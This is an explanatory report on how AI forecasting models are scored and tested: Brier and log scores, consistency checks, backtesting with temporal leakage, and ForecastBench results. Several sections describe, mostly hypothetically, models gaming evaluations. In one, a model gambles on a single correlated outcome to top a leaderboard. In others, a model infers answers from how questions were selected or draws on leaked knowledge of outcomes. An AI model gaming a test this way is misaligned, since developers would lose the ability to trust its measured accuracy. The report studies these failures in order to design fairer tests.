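*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The stated probability affects only (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. If a model's own estimate is 80%, its expected score under that estimate is 0.16 for an answer of 80%, 0.17 for 90% and 0.20 for 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if honest probabilities give the best expected score. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this proof to justify scoring AI forecasters by the Brier score instead of by their trading profits, which also depend on the size and timing of their bets. An honest model can still score badly if its own estimates are poor.

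Some natural alternatives are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *p* and the outcome, a model that estimated the chance at 80% would minimize its expected penalty by forecasting 100%. Counting how often forecasts fall on the right side of 50% has a different fault, because it gives 51% and 99% the same credit. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that rewarding a model only for correct predictions made its calibration worse. Using only a version of the Brier score as the reward discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions, so they combined the two rewards.

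The *logarithmic score* is also proper. In the version where lower is better, a forecast of probability *p* scores −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score on confident mistakes. If an event forecast at 99.99% doesn't happen, the Brier score is almost 1, its maximum, but the logarithmic score is 9.2. If the forecast was 100%, the logarithmic score is infinite, so one such error makes the average over all forecasts infinite.

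Both rules depend on testers recording the outcomes correctly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and that automated checking of outcomes has had error rates of 1% to 5%. Suppose testers record the wrong outcome 5% of the time, in either direction. They will then record an event with a true chance of 1% as having happened 5.9% of the time (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05). Under either rule, a model does best by forecasting 5.9% instead of the honest answer, 1%.

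### What a Brier score is made of

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

*Uncertainty* depends only on the questions. If a share *b* of the events happen, it equals *b*(1 − *b*), which is largest when half of them happen. To calculate the other parts, testers group forecasts that state the same probability. *Calibration error* is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. *Discrimination* is the average squared gap between that share and the overall share *b*. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts. Statisticians usually call discrimination "resolution", but forecasters also use that word for the moment when a question's outcome becomes known.

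Suppose it rains on 60 of 200 days. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Another says 90% on 50 days, of which 45 are wet, and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 are wet. A third says 100% on the same 50 days and 0% on the rest.

| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
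| 100% or 0% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The overconfident forecaster is worse calibrated than the one who always states the base rate, but scores much better by telling most wet days from dry ones.

Paleka and colleagues make the same point with the election of a pope from 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one of the 100 wins. A better-informed forecaster might give 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster looks badly calibrated, because 20% of the favorites win when the forecast was 10%, but still gets a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better).

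A Brier score on its own doesn't show how skilled a model's forecasts are. A score of 0.09 is good for the rain forecasts, but if only 10% of the events happen, a model can get 0.09 by forecasting 10% every time. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with the base rate on 3,000 questions from Polymarket. When a market price is available, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract the model's Brier score from the market's, so a model that copies the market gets zero.

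The mix of questions can also decide which model ranks first. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 about rare events, each with a 5% chance. A model that predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% on every even-odds question scores 0.125. A second model gives 5% for every rare event but improves its score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15. It ranks higher, with an overall score of about 0.10, but someone who wants warning of rare disasters might prefer the first model.

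### How many questions a comparison needs

Average Brier scores are noisy. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a mean of 0.157 for human experts on 157 questions, with a standard error of 0.019, so the 95% interval is about 0.12 to 0.19. On a set of 41 questions, the standard error was 0.031.

The same paper concludes that the experts did far better than OpenAI's o3, based on the experts' median score of 0.0225 against o3's 0.1352. The experts' mean score was higher, and so worse, than o3's score. A median ignores how large the worst misses were, and those misses make up much of a Brier score. Testers should compare means on the same questions.

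Using the same questions also reduces noise. When one model scores badly on a question, the other usually does too, so Miller recommends averaging the differences between their scores on each question. Suppose each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.82. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.82)) = 0.15.

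If *s* is that standard deviation and *d* is the true difference between the models' average scores, the number of questions needed is about

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s*/*d*)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a difference of 0.01 when *s* is 0.15, testers need about 1,760 independent questions. If each model answered a separate set, they would need about 9,800 questions per model. Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 440 shared questions.

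A standard deviation of 0.15 is realistic. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that when two forecasts for an event differ by *g* and the event's true probability is *q*, the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 2*g*√(*q*(1 − *q*)). At even odds this equals *g*, so 0.15 corresponds to forecasts that are 15 percentage points apart. Their own calculation gives 1,392 questions to detect a difference of 0.01, because they test only whether a model beats the market, not whether it does worse.

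All these figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about share prices, mortgage rates and the dollar may all depend on what the Federal Reserve does in April. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions are equivalent to only about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For example, 1,760 questions in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 168 independent questions.

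Questions in real forecasting tests can depend on the same event. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecasting system on 1,344 questions about regularly updated data such as share prices and economic statistics. Some questions differ only in their end date, so a single early shock could affect several answers.

### Topping a leaderboard by gambling

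When many questions depend on one event, a model can come first by guessing how that event will turn out. In an example that Paleka and colleagues work through with coin flips, suppose an election is a toss-up. If party A wins, each event on a long list has a two-thirds chance of happening, and if party B wins, each has a one-third chance. Before the election, the honest forecast for every event is 50%. A gambling model assumes that A will win and says 67% every time. These are their expected Brier scores:

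| Model | If A wins | If B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (50%) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Gambling on A (67%) | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |

With enough questions, the gambler beats the honest model about half the time, even though the gambler's expected score is worse. If another model gambles on B, the honest model will almost never come first. If the election fully determines every answer, a gambler that gives a probability of 100% or 0% on every question gets either a perfect score or the worst possible one.

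Some people in forecasting contests base many answers on one assumption to improve their chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted trying to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than the accuracy of each answer. A language model can get the same advantage by accident. If 20 models lean toward different candidates in an election, the top-scoring model probably leaned toward the winner, and its score will overstate how well it will do next time. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models stick to one assumption across questions, because their forecasts are often inconsistent.

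One recommendation is to test over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date. The result of any given election is then unknown in at most one period. A model that guesses the outcome of an independent 50-50 event in each of five periods has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

### Contradictions that testers can find now

Testers can't calculate any of these scores until the outcome is known, which could take a decade for a forecast about 2036. But they can find some mistakes immediately. If a model gives event A a 60% chance and not-A a 50% chance, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, although nobody can tell which.

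*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this idea for models whose answers people can't easily judge. One of its tests used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. Yet in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.1 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Even a program this strong can misjudge a position, and an amateur can prove it without knowing the right evaluation.

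In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues applied ten checks to forecasts. To illustrate three of them, suppose a model gives a 40% chance of an interest rate cut in March and a 30% chance of a cut in April.

- *Negation*: The chance of no cut in March must be 60%.
- *Conjunction*: The chance of cuts in both months can't be more than 30%, the smaller of the two figures. With chances of 70% and 80% instead, it would also have to be at least 50%, because the two add up to 150%.
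- *Conditional*: If the model also gives a 50% chance of an April cut on the assumption that there is one in March, the chance of both must be 40% × 50% = 20%.

Paleka and colleagues compare violations of different rules by treating the model's probabilities as prices for bets and calculating the *arbitrage*, the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability that A happens and a 50% probability that it doesn't. At those prices, a ticket worth $1 if A happens sells for 60 cents, and one worth $1 if it doesn't sells for 50 cents. Someone who sells the model both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1, making 10 cents whether or not A happens.

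The researchers' measure uses a market whose prices move as people trade. If a model gives A a probability *a* and not-A a probability *b*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

The measure is about 0.01 for forecasts of 60% and 50%, the level at which they count a check as failed. It is about 0.06 for 89% and 1%, although both pairs add up to a total 10 points away from 100%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100% because the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

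Models have often failed these checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading reasoning model in 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of questions taken from forecasting sites. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, with access to a search engine. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the totals were still off by about 22 percentage points (the root-mean-square gap).

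### Does consistency predict accuracy?

A model that always says 50% passes the negation check without knowing anything about the events. It also passes the conjunction check, since 50% is within the permitted range of 0% to 50%, but it fails the conditional check, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. Still, no set of checks can rule out ignorance. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) note in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a forecaster who is certain of one absurdly specific outcome, such as every share price rising by exactly 150%, is perfectly consistent.

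Consistency is therefore a useful guide to accuracy only if more consistent models also tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with eight language models from 2024, most of them both with and without written reasoning. They used questions whose outcomes were known but came after the models' training data, some from forecasting sites and others written from news articles. The table shows the correlation between arbitrage profit and Brier score, so a positive figure means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

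| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did well on both sets, perhaps partly because a model can't pass it by always forecasting 50%. The negation check's correlation had the wrong sign on the news questions. Another measure of inconsistency, based on statistical testing, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

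These results are encouraging but uncertain. With 15 forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.86. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam that doesn't involve forecasting, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined arbitrage figures. A developer who already knows a model's exam results may therefore learn only a little more from testing its consistency.

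Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship among 15 more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They asked each model 14 related questions about a share's return on the next trading day, for 100 combinations of share and date. The models' rankings by consistency and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar bet for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Consistency clearly separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with only 32 for Brier scores.

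Part of that correlation is built in, because both measures use the same forecasts and contradictions raise the Brier score whatever happens. If a model gives A a 60% chance and not-A a 50% chance, changing these to 55% and 45% lowers its average score by 0.0025 whether or not A happens. Some models' training data may also have covered the dates in the test, which could have improved their accuracy. All the questions were about share returns, so the relationship may be weaker for elections or wars.

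Removing contradictions from a model's forecasts does not necessarily make them more accurate. If a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. But if 40% was right for the smaller margin, the change makes that forecast worse. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts in a similar way and found no reliable gain in accuracy.

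Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing GPT-5.1's forecasts. Moving each set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction and lowered the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile them also removed every contradiction, but raised the Brier score by 4.0%. A model trained on past outcomes as well as consistency, and able to read the reasoning behind each forecast, did best. It lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, though it left some contradictions. Without the reasoning, it lowered the score by only 2.7%. So most of that model's improvement came from using the evidence behind the forecasts, which a consistency score doesn't measure.

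Results also depend on how testers ask the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, its contradictions almost disappeared. When they asked the questions separately and added an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, contradictions increased, and some remarks made them about ten times as large. People usually ask one question at a time and often mention irrelevant things, so tests that use only complete, tidy lists will make the model look more consistent than it is in use.

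Consistency checks are most useful for distant events, where testers have little else to go on. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about share returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, more than three times the figure for the next day, although the distant questions were also longer and more complicated, which may explain some of the increase. Testers can measure these contradictions now, but they can't calculate a Brier score for the ten-year forecasts until 2035.

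## Can a model be tested on past events as if they had not happened yet?

Developers *backtest* a model by picking a date in the past, asking the model about events after it, and grading the answers immediately, because they already know what happened. This lets a developer choose between two versions of a model this week, without waiting until 2035 to score their ten-year forecasts or even months to score forecasts about next spring.

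Financial analysts have long tested trading rules on past events. To test a rule such as "buy any company priced at less than ten times last year's earnings", they need only old prices and accounts, because the rule contains no knowledge of later events. *Backtesting with LLMs*, a post by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, contrasts such rules with human traders, whom nobody backtests because they can't forget what they know. Asking traders today how they would have bet before the 2016 Brexit vote would be pointless. A language model has the same problem with everything in its training data.

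A backtest of a language model has four steps:

1. Choose a *forecast date* later than the model's knowledge cutoff.
2. Collect questions that someone could have asked on that date and that testers can now answer.
3. Let the model research each question using only material published before the forecast date.
4. Record its probabilities and score them against the outcomes.

For example, a backtest with a forecast date of July 1, 2026 can include the question of whether the first estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter would be above 0.6%. The quarter was over by then, but the Office for National Statistics didn't publish its estimate until August 13.

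*Temporal leakage* occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage through what a model reads during the test from leakage through its training data. The choice of questions can also reveal answers, even to a model that has read nothing from after the forecast date.

### Questions that give away their answers

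Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester reused the question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025. A model that knows the tester already has the answer can work out that it is "no", without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, found that a model could work out the answers in a similar way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another.

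If a model would otherwise score 0.20 on every question but gets a perfect score on 10% of them, its average Brier score improves to 0.18. That 0.02 improvement is as large as many of the differences between models that testers want to measure. Paleka and colleagues have not proved that models exploit these clues, but testers can easily remove them by keeping only questions whose answer they could have confirmed by the time of the test, whatever it turned out to be.

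Questions written afterwards from news articles have a different problem, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from the same dataset, without giving it any news. It answered over 80% of new yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method scored only 55% on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, another forecasting site.

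Writing questions from the news after the fact can also leave events out of the test. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so a question-writer is unlikely to ask about its revenue that autumn. Forecasters in 2024 could easily have faced that question, and most would have been surprised that the answer was zero.

### Search results from the future

Forecasters need recent news, so a realistic test on past events lets the model search the web. Many researchers have relied on a search engine's date filter to hide anything published after the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 Metaculus questions, they searched Google for pages dated before the question opened and had a language model check about 100 pages for information from after that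 date. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions.

| Leakage found | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving strong evidence of the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The language model gave the same grade as human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were small. The percentages are approximate, but errors of a few points wouldn't make the date filters acceptable. Leakage was worse for older questions. About 46% of the pages found on Google for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025, probably because website owners had had more time to update the older pages.

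A date filter selects pages by their listed date, but the model reads their current text. One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article that contained nothing new but appeared beside a snippet about a launch in December 2023. Checking the date on the page doesn't always help, since one page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Missing information can also be a clue. If a detailed timeline of US-Iran conflict runs to 2025 and doesn't mention a war, there probably wasn't one by 2024.

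To measure the effect on forecasts, the researchers took 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page revealing the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score of 0.244 without any pages and 0.242 with only leak-free pages, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Given only the pages with strong evidence or the answer itself, it scored 0.108. In an ordinary backtest, the model would have to find those pages among many others, and some questions would have none, so the average improvement from leakage would probably be smaller.

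Even an unedited page can leak information about later events through its position in search results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to before 2020, pages about US politics appeared near the top, although the date was not strongly associated with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. This is likely because search engines rank old pages partly by what has become important since.

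Some testers use a language model to filter the results, as *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes. But filters can remove too much. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) points out that the filter in that paper compares pages with the known answer. The filter once withheld a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. Filtering can also make a model look better at forecasting than it is. If an article first pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it, the filter removes the whole article, so the model never sees evidence that might have misled a forecaster at the time.

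### What the model already remembers

Testers can control what a model reads during a backtest, but they can't remove what it learned in training. They therefore usually choose a forecast date after the model's declared knowledge cutoff, though that cutoff may be wrong by months.

Paleka and colleagues give a possible example of leakage. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a declared cutoff of October 2023 and, when asked about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, did not report one. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it answered that the two had met on November 15, a date that became public only on November 8. But the researchers concede that this may not be leakage, because in October the press was already discussing a November visit and the date could have been a guess.

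Training a model on past forecasting questions can cause leakage too. A model that has learned who won an election can work out who won the earlier primary in the winner's party. Developers can avoid this by training on questions in date order, but the model then practices forecasting only a short way ahead.

A model can benefit from leaked information without remembering the outcome clearly. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that a leak moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the probability the model would have given without the leak to the actual outcome. This multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − *w*. The Brier score squares the error, so the leak multiplies the score by (1 − *w*)².

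Suppose a model with no memory of an event's outcome would have given the event a 30% chance, and it happened. The model's Brier score would be 0.49, where lower is better. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 100%, the forecast becomes 65% and the score falls to about 0.12, a quarter of what it was. If the forecast without the memory was 90%, the same halfway shift only improves the score from 0.01 to 0.0025. Leakage therefore improves scores most on surprising events, where a good score would otherwise be the best evidence of forecasting skill.

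Testers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorized the answers, but four of the five did well enough on the earlier questions to suggest leakage, probably because a model's background knowledge gradually goes out of date after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that testers can't distinguish this effect from leakage using forecasts and outcomes alone.

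One solution is to also test a second model with an earlier cutoff, which can't have memorized any of the answers. Suppose the first model has a Brier score of 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.19 on later ones, while the older model scores 0.20 and 0.22 on the same two sets. The older model's change suggests that 0.02 of the first model's 0.05 difference isn't due to leakage. The remaining 0.03 is the estimated effect of leakage, so the first model's adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.17. This assumes that without leakage, both models' scores would have changed by the same amount.

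Another method is to check whether errors jump at the cutoff. Using such methods, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among leading models. In five other cases where the simple comparison had raised suspicion, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested, though they could have missed small effects. *HindsightBench* (2026) describes a cheaper audit of where a model's knowledge actually ends, which cost $19 to $30 for a mid-range commercial model.

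### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Economists would like to test models on decades of data, most of it from before any model's cutoff. Some tell the model not to use anything it knows about later events. *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper by Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), checks whether this works.

In one test, researchers told a model that the date was May 15, 2005, and that it should use no knowledge from after May 15, 2002, apart from the statistics provided. They gave it recent figures for interest rates, growth and inflation and asked for the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year later. They then changed the current date to one far beyond the model's release and kept the statistics and the 2002 limit the same. A model that followed the instruction would have the same information both times, so its forecasts should be similar. The researchers ran such tests for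 interest rates, inflation and economic growth on models including Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and none of the models passed.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a model recalled the actual interest rate, because something else may have caused the model to treat a distant year differently. But a failure casts serious doubt on backtests that depend on such an instruction.

A model tested on past events may have an unfair advantage even if it doesn't recall the outcomes. If it is asked to forecast 2005, its training data include speeches, policy debates and news reports from that time, which help it interpret the few figures in the prompt. When it forecasts next year, it will have the figures but not that background, unless it can find it by searching. Eliseev and Seleznev call this *context bias*. Because of it, a model's accuracy on a well-documented past may overstate its accuracy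 on the future.

### Saving the evidence in advance

Testers can keep later edits to web pages from revealing the outcome by saving the pages before the outcome is known. FutureSearch collects 10,000 to 20,000 pages about each question while the question is still open. Its forecasting systems later search these saved pages without internet access. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 1,417 questions and 15 million documents.

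The model can find only the pages the company saved, and these may leave out something a forecaster would have looked up. Wang and colleagues also note that the search tool still uses Google's current ranking to order the saved pages, so later events can affect which ones appear first. And newer models need newer questions, so the company has to keep collecting pages in advance.

FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the results. Its own system ranks first on the latest version of its benchmark, scoring 0.116 and beating Claude Opus 4.8, the best single model in the table, by 0.010. The company has published the questions, which lets others test their own systems, but it keeps the workings of its system private. It also left out the newest models at their highest settings because a full run of each would cost more than $6,000. The company does warn customers not to rely on benchmarks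 to judge its forecasts. Its benchmark questions cover a few months, while its stock forecasts extend at least five years ahead.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) used an existing archive of monthly copies of Reddit discussions from January 2024 to January 2026. After filtering, the archive contained about 18.3 million posts and comments. The search tool returns only those written before the forecast date. The paper tested nine open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 216 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket.

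Searching Reddit improved the Brier scores of eight models (lower is better). Qwen3-32B had the largest relative gain, from 0.234 to 0.179. Reddit helped most with sports and awards and did the most harm on entertainment questions, nearly all of which were about whether a song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't reach number one, and models without Reddit usually got these questions right. With Reddit, they often treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence that a song would reach number one.

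Hindcast's archive prevents leakage through searches, but the choice of questions reintroduces information about the outcomes. Ye and colleagues wanted questions that Reddit users had discussed, so they had a language model rate how strongly earlier posts supported what eventually happened. They kept only questions for which the posts strongly supported the actual outcome. Wang and colleagues object that this favors questions the archive already answers.

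For example, suppose Reddit users are right about 70 of 100 events and wrong about 30. If testers keep only the 70, a model that always repeats the Reddit users' predictions will get a perfect score, although it would be wrong 30% of the time in use. Hindcast's selection probably made the task easier too, but it can't have been that extreme, since the best model with Reddit access picked the right outcome only 73% of the time.

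Ye and colleagues also balanced the answers, choosing 106 "yes" questions and 110 "no" questions from a larger group in which 83% of the answers were "no". Always forecasting a 17% chance of "yes" would score about 0.14 on the larger group, which is better than Qwen's 0.179 on the balanced set, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable.

Wang and colleagues combined about 20 million saved news pages with live web pages. A language model screened the web pages and withheld 16% of them. It saw neither the questions nor the answers, so that it would not favor either outcome. The researchers looked for events in calendars and news from before their forecast date of July 1, 2026, but they admit that they could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the 287 questions.

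All eight models tested with searches improved, and the saved news alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement from both sources together. The saved news pages were public before the forecast date, so leaks from the live web can't explain most of the gain.

### Buffers and models trained on old text

Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months between a model's stated cutoff and the forecast date, in case the cutoff is inaccurate. Setting the forecast date after the model's release is safer, because developers usually don't change a released version. But a developer testing an unreleased model can't do that, and even a short gap uses up much of the available time.

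Suppose a model's cutoff is the end of January and its developer tests it at the end of July. The developer can ask about six months of outcomes, or three with a three-month buffer. With the buffer, the test can include only forecasts up to three months ahead, so it provides little evidence about forecasts for 2028. The available period has been shrinking as cutoffs move closer to release dates, and it could disappear if developers begin updating their models continuously.

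Training a model only on text from before a certain date would allow tests over much longer periods. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. The paper measured how unexpected short descriptions of historical events were to the model. This measure rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

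However, some later information got into the training data. The model has information about parts of the Second World War and the division of Germany, and an earlier version had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Such facts can come from documents with the wrong date or from modern introductions to old books. Software for transcribing scanned pages can also insert them by mistake. The researchers then used Claude models to help train talkie to hold conversations, which may have added other modern influences.

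Talkie did worse on standard tests than an otherwise identical model trained on modern web pages, even after the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Eliseev and Seleznev note that date-limited models are still several orders of magnitude smaller than leading ones. Date-limited models could help researchers study how forecasting ability changes with a model's size or with how far ahead an event is. They can't show how accurate a developer's latest model will be, because that model has different abilities and was trained on much more recent text.

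### What a clean backtest supports

If testers can prevent leakage, a backtest can show how well a model would have forecast a particular kind of question over a particular period. The result applies to the search tools and time horizon they used. Unlike a consistency check, a backtest compares the model's probabilities with what happened. If it is large enough, it can also be used to compare models on the same questions.

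The five best models in Wang and colleagues' test had Brier scores within about 0.01 of each other. If the differences between two models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier example, a test with 287 independent questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.025 or more. The real test is probably less sensitive, because all the questions share a forecast date and some outcomes may depend on the same events.

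Developers can also overestimate a model's performance by testing many versions and keeping the best. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, but chance makes their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best score will, on average, be about 0.019 better than the versions' true average. A fair estimate requires testing the chosen version on questions that played no part in the choice.

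Even a large, fair backtest contains only the surprises of the period it covers. In one case that Wang and colleagues examined, a central bank's published guidance helped models correct their forecasts. A model that learned to trust such guidance could do well while central banks kept to their plans but badly in a crisis that forced them to change course. On 76 of the 287 questions, the models did worse on average than a constant 50% forecast, both with and without searches. One of these questions was about a film whose opening ticket sales fell short of every published forecast, so searching only gave the models more of the same mistaken predictions. Testers can count how often the public consensus was wrong last summer, but they can't assume that it will be wrong equally often, or about the same things, next year.

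## What have tests on real future events shown?

The outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet can't leak into a model's training data or search results. Two public projects regularly test AI systems on such events. ForecastBench compares them with *superforecasters*, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. FutureEval, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, compares them with the site's professional forecasters. The organizers of both reported in 2026 that they could no longer clearly distinguish the best AI systems' performance from that of the human forecasters.

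### How ForecastBench compares forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, half are *dataset questions*, which a program writes from templates and regularly updated data. One asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular swimming record a month later. The other half are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally toward a system's overall score.

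*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 questions in July 2024. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), compared with 0.122 for the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Newer systems answer newer questions, which may be harder or easier, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the system's score. If the price was 70% and the event happened, the market scores 0.09. A system that forecast 80% scores 0.04, so its adjusted score is −0.05. A negative adjusted score means the system beat the market.

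Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how other forecasters did. Suppose superforecasters score 0.10 on a 2024 question set and an old model scores 0.14. On a 2026 set, the old model scores 0.20 and a new model scores 0.16. The old model did 0.06 worse on the 2026 set, so the method treats it as 0.06 harder and adjusts the new model's score to 0.10, level with the superforecasters. But if half of the old model's decline came from outdated knowledge, the 2026 set is only 0.03 harder, and the new model's adjusted score should be 0.13. To limit this error, the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff, as the pseudonymous analyst Dominus notes in *The Copier Line* (2026).

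A system appears on the full leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts, because the institute found it needs about that long to estimate accuracy reliably. A preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, lists a system once at least 225 of them have resolved, usually after about ten days.

### The finding of likely parity

In October 2025, superforecasters led with an adjusted score of 0.081 (lower is better), and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

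In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. For each system, it tested the hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for a system from the forecasting company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time, which doesn't mean there is a 41% chance that they are equally accurate.

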